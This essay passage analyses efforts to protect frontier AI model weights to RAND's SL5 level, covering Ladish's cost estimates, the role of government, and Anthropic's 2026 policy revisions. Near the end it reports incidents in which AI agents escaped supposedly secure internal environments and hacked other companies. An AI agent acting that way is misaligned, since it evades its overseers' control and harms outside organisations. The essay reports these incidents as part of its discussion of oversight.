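Ladish thinks engineers could protect weights in a data centre with something similar to the security chip in recent iPhones and Pixels, and he gave this as an example of the research that remains. The phone's chip is separate from its other hardware, checks its software at start-up and handles much of the encryption. A hacker who takes over the rest of the phone still can't get into the chip.

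It would have to protect much more data than the phone chip, which guards a few small keys. The weights run to terabytes, and many processors use them at once. In early 2025, the policy researcher Miles Brundage reported in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that confidential computing, which RAND expects at SL4, could not yet handle full-sized production models and had not been tested enough against serious attackers. The remaining work is engineering, which fits Ladish's claim, but it can still take years.

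### Five years and a third of the budget

Ladish gave an estimate of up to five years, which he attributed to RAND. He first applied it to part of the research alone, but a few minutes later he said it could take five years to reach SL5, which would also include building everything. He also said he didn't know enough to judge whether the figure was right, and invited the audience to prove it wrong.

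Five years from the talk is early 2029, some months later than the target of Thiergart's SL5 Task Force.

Ladish's own guess was that SL5 would take about a third of the total budget of an AI company, or of the AI division of a larger one, though he said the guess was not well calibrated. He told Filan that money is necessary but not sufficient. He thinks security at this level is similar to building a model better than GPT-4, which no amount of money guarantees because a company also has to know who the right people are and hire them.

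Ladish says that Google's best security staff could supply 70 percent of what is needed, and an ordinary company's staff only 20 percent. If he is roughly right, most AI companies would have to recruit from a very small group of people before they could spend a third of their budget well.

### Why companies would stop short

Ladish thinks AI companies care about preventing theft, because their models are valuable and most people who work there don't want a catastrophe. He thinks these motives might get companies to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but not to SL5.

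Suppose two companies each have $3 billion, and one spends $1 billion of it on security while the other spends nothing on security. The first has $2 billion left for everything else, including chips and researchers, and the second has $3 billion. Real rivals spend something on security, so the gap would be smaller, but a company that is the only one to pay for SL5 still falls behind. Ladish calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone would be better off if all the companies paid, but each company is better off not paying.

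Brundage thinks the direct spending matters less than the lost speed. If fewer employees can use the weights, fewer can contribute to the project, and if teams can't discuss their methods, fewer people work on each problem. Brundage wrote that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, and that a measure that slowed a company down by 50 percent would be untenable. At half speed, a company with a three-month lead would lose it in six months.

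Staff can also leave. Ladish pointed out to Filan that star researchers, who can earn millions of dollars a year and choose their employer, probably don't want to move to a secure facility in the desert.

Customers do little to punish poor security. OpenAI once had a fault that let users see the titles of other people's chats. It was embarrassing, but Ladish says it didn't hurt OpenAI's business at all. He compares AI companies to start-ups, which have good reason to neglect security, since they are much more likely to fail because nobody wants the product than because somebody hacks them.

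### What a government could add

Ladish concludes that companies won't reach SL5 without heavy government involvement, which he called "a hot take".

Apart from the incentive problem, he argues that governments employ the best attackers. Companies normally test their defences by hiring people to break in, but state hackers are better than the best of these testers. States can also do things that would be illegal for a tester, such as planting a spy among the staff or tampering with a supplier's software. Without attackers of that quality, a company that thinks it has reached SL5 has no good way to check, and it can't legally buy this kind of help.

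The government could also protect the buildings. "You need people with guns," Ladish said, because network security is worthless if somebody can walk into the data centre and leave with the hard drives. It could screen staff too, because intelligence agencies have experience catching spies and employment law limits what a company may ask job applicants.

Screening has a limit that Ladish didn't discuss. Brundage says requiring everyone at a frontier AI company to have a security clearance would be unworkable, because so many essential staff are not US citizens. A government could still screen the much smaller group who can access the weights.

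Finally, Ladish argues for having fewer sites to defend. Even if every company had to aim for SL5, some would do it badly, and a thief needs to steal from only one of them.

He was just as clear that he didn't want to hand the whole job to the government. The government has a poor defensive record, and hackers have broken into even the NSA and the FBI. Most of the best defensive engineers work at technology companies, which can pay them more. AI companies also understand their own systems better, and Ladish expects AI to become important for defence.

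Ladish said that AI companies are not set up to keep secrets from states the way the Manhattan Project was. The comparison supports his case less than he suggests. The project had military guards, isolated sites and government screening, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed the screening, and others still gave its bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

Ladish is also "quite worried" about a government having exclusive control of one of the most powerful technologies ever, given how governments have abused their powers before. This worry is in tension with his argument for fewer sites, because a single national project would be the easiest to guard but would also give one government that exclusive control.

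Ladish proposes a partnership between government and companies, but admits that he has no clear plan for one. It might involve full or partial nationalisation, or the government might only secure the data centres. It would probably separate the training and testing of models from the commercial side of the company. He said he didn't know what precedents existed or what would be politically feasible.

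He outlined what each side would contribute but didn't say who would decide how the models are used. He said only that people would need ways to hold the government accountable. A partnership could meet every security requirement in the talk and still end in the monopoly he wants to avoid.

The US government's public steps fall well short of the mandatory effort Ladish asked for. The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI advises companies on distillation. The White House has announced a framework for evaluating what frontier models can do, but *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House is not releasing the text, so outsiders can't check whether the framework sets any expectations for companies' own security.

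### Is protection from states worth attempting?

Brundage uses the half-joking term "security doomers" for people who think nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worth it.

Some of RAND's experts took the first view of top-priority operations. Nobody can refute them yet, since no company has tried SL5. But to meet RAND's definition, a system only has to be one that could plausibly thwart most such attacks, and a company that fell short of that could still make theft much slower and more expensive.

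Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led a rewrite of Anthropic's main safety policy, supports the second view. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he explains why he led the rewrite, speaking only for himself. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach capabilities for which the old policy seemed to require protection from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. For instance, the company might have to offer its models only in very limited settings.

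Karnofsky and Ladish hardly disagree about the difficulty. "Not within two years" is compatible with "up to five years".

Ladish and Karnofsky disagree about whether anyone can get the companies to slow down together. Ladish told The Cognitive Revolution in May 2026 that the race is a coordination problem that people should try to solve. Karnofsky doesn't think it is a coordination problem. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by one of the leaders as an opportunity. If he is right, a voluntary agreement would fail, and only a government could impose the slowdown that SL5 seems to need.

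Brundage accepts that the costs are real, so he would protect only the weights, and only those of the models that most need it. Almost nobody needs direct access to the weights. Most researchers can send questions to a model without being able to copy it. He would largely give up on protecting research ideas, because an employee can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. He also wants governments and philanthropists to pay for shared tools so that each company doesn't have to develop its own.

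Brundage cites the private keys behind secure websites as evidence that strong security can coexist with mass use. Billions of people depend on these keys, and their owners routinely keep them safe. However, the most important keys can stay offline in a vault most of the time, while model weights have to be in use on many machines whenever a customer asks a question. The comparison works better for a model that a company keeps for its own researchers.

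This narrower goal is easier to reach than Ladish's, but it leaves out the training code, which he thinks is probably more important than the weights. Brundage replies that ideas are useful only to somebody with enough chips, which governments can control. Relying on chip controls is reasonable only against a thief who is short of chips.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. The commitment didn't depend on what other companies did.

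The next version dropped that. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protection from states is now mostly among the recommendations. For models that could do the work of large, top-tier research teams, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" but says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. At that point, the company itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects and monitor its internal AI development closely. It also makes some commitments that apply only if it can be confident that competitors are doing the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps this structure.

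Even the recommendation is one level below what Ladish wants, and SL4 is not meant to stop the top-priority operations that he expects.

Anthropic's stated reason is close to Ladish's incentive argument. If one developer paused to improve its protections while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds a second justification. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a capability threshold could force Anthropic to take very costly measures or pause, which gave it a reason not to make that finding. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, although he doesn't think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements.

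The revision is good evidence for Ladish's prediction, even though a company that wants to keep building models has an interest in saying that it can't stop. Anthropic had made the commitment publicly and had staff whose job was to keep it, but still decided that it couldn't promise this much security on its own.

Karnofsky also doubts that protecting weights should come first. He thinks the old policy got Anthropic to put more people and effort into security, especially into limiting how much data can leave its servers. But he worries that this drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would help against all kinds of attack.

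Anthropic is still pursuing stronger protection. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, includes what it calls "moonshot" research. In April 2026 it began two such projects, one of them a mock research environment under extreme security. In May it postponed the first phase from mid-May to the end of September to free people for general improvements. It also said that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, by which time powerful AI might exist.

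By October, Anthropic had built a prototype of its main workflows under those conditions and run real workloads on it to see how much productivity would be lost. It plans to run some models for use in isolated environments soon, and has begun introducing some of the necessary controls into its ordinary systems. The prototype did not have matching physical security. Anthropic's October update gives no figure for the lost productivity. Such a figure would be the first real check on the guesses Ladish and others have made about cost.

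The second project checks that Anthropic's servers use a particular set of weights to produce their answers. This would help detect tampering, but it wouldn't stop a thief from copying the weights.

Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of 2027, about six months before its July 2027 target for hardening its systems across the board.

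### From stolen weights to AI agents

In 2026 Ladish talks less about foreign thieves and more about the models themselves. *Former Anthropic security leader warns AI agents are becoming too autonomous* (Cirrone, 2026) reports his view that humanity lacks real strategies for keeping autonomous AI agents under control. Hiscott and colleagues describe incidents that give him some support, in which agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. Security experts told Scientific American that such incidents called for tighter oversight rather than panic (Hall, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*).

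Ladish's main remedy has also changed. In the May interview he called it "pretty insane" to go ahead now with full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems. He thought people might be ready for it in five or ten years. In the meantime, he wants companies to keep making useful products, including medicines, while governments track advanced chips. The United States and China would each know where the other's chips are and roughly what they are used for, so they could agree to hold back on the most dangerous work. Ladish thinks the monitoring is technically quite feasible and that the biggest difficulty is political.

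Such a deal needs some trust, but Ladish expects both governments to become paranoid once AI can take over a country's computers without anyone noticing. The monitoring equipment would be an obvious target, because a country that secretly controlled it could make forbidden work look harmless. Ladish is more hopeful about a slower transition, in which people remain better than AI at strategy and can use their own AI agents to defend their systems, even against states.

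A country can probably let a rival monitor its chips and still keep its weights secret, at least if the monitoring is a simple count. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors checked each other's missiles without learning how to build the warheads, and an inspector can likewise count processors without copying a model.

A ban on recursive self-improvement would be much harder to check. A model designing its successor may run on the same chips as one writing software for a customer, and the two may look alike from outside. An inspector might need to see what the model is working on to tell them apart, which could reveal the research methods and training code that Ladish most wants to protect. The monitoring equipment would also have to send reports out of the building, which conflicts with RAND's advice to isolate the network at SL5. A very low-bandwidth connection might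 be enough to report a chip count, but probably not a detailed account of the work.

Anthropic's policy suggests the conflict could be reduced if developers were under a credible safety regime, because they would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. That could work for American companies under one regulator, but it seems much less plausible for the United States and China, whose intelligence services would presumably keep spying on each other. A halt would also preserve the gap between the two countries, giving the one that was behind more reason to steal. The chips needed to run a stolen model would be easier to hide than those needed to train one.

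An agreement would therefore make good security more important, but also easier to achieve. Companies would lose less by slowing down if their rivals had to slow down too, and engineers would have more time for the research that Ladish thought might take five years. For now, Anthropic intends only to publish options for governments to address the speed of AI development, particularly under recursive self-improvement, by 15 January 2027, or to explain by then why it has decided not to.
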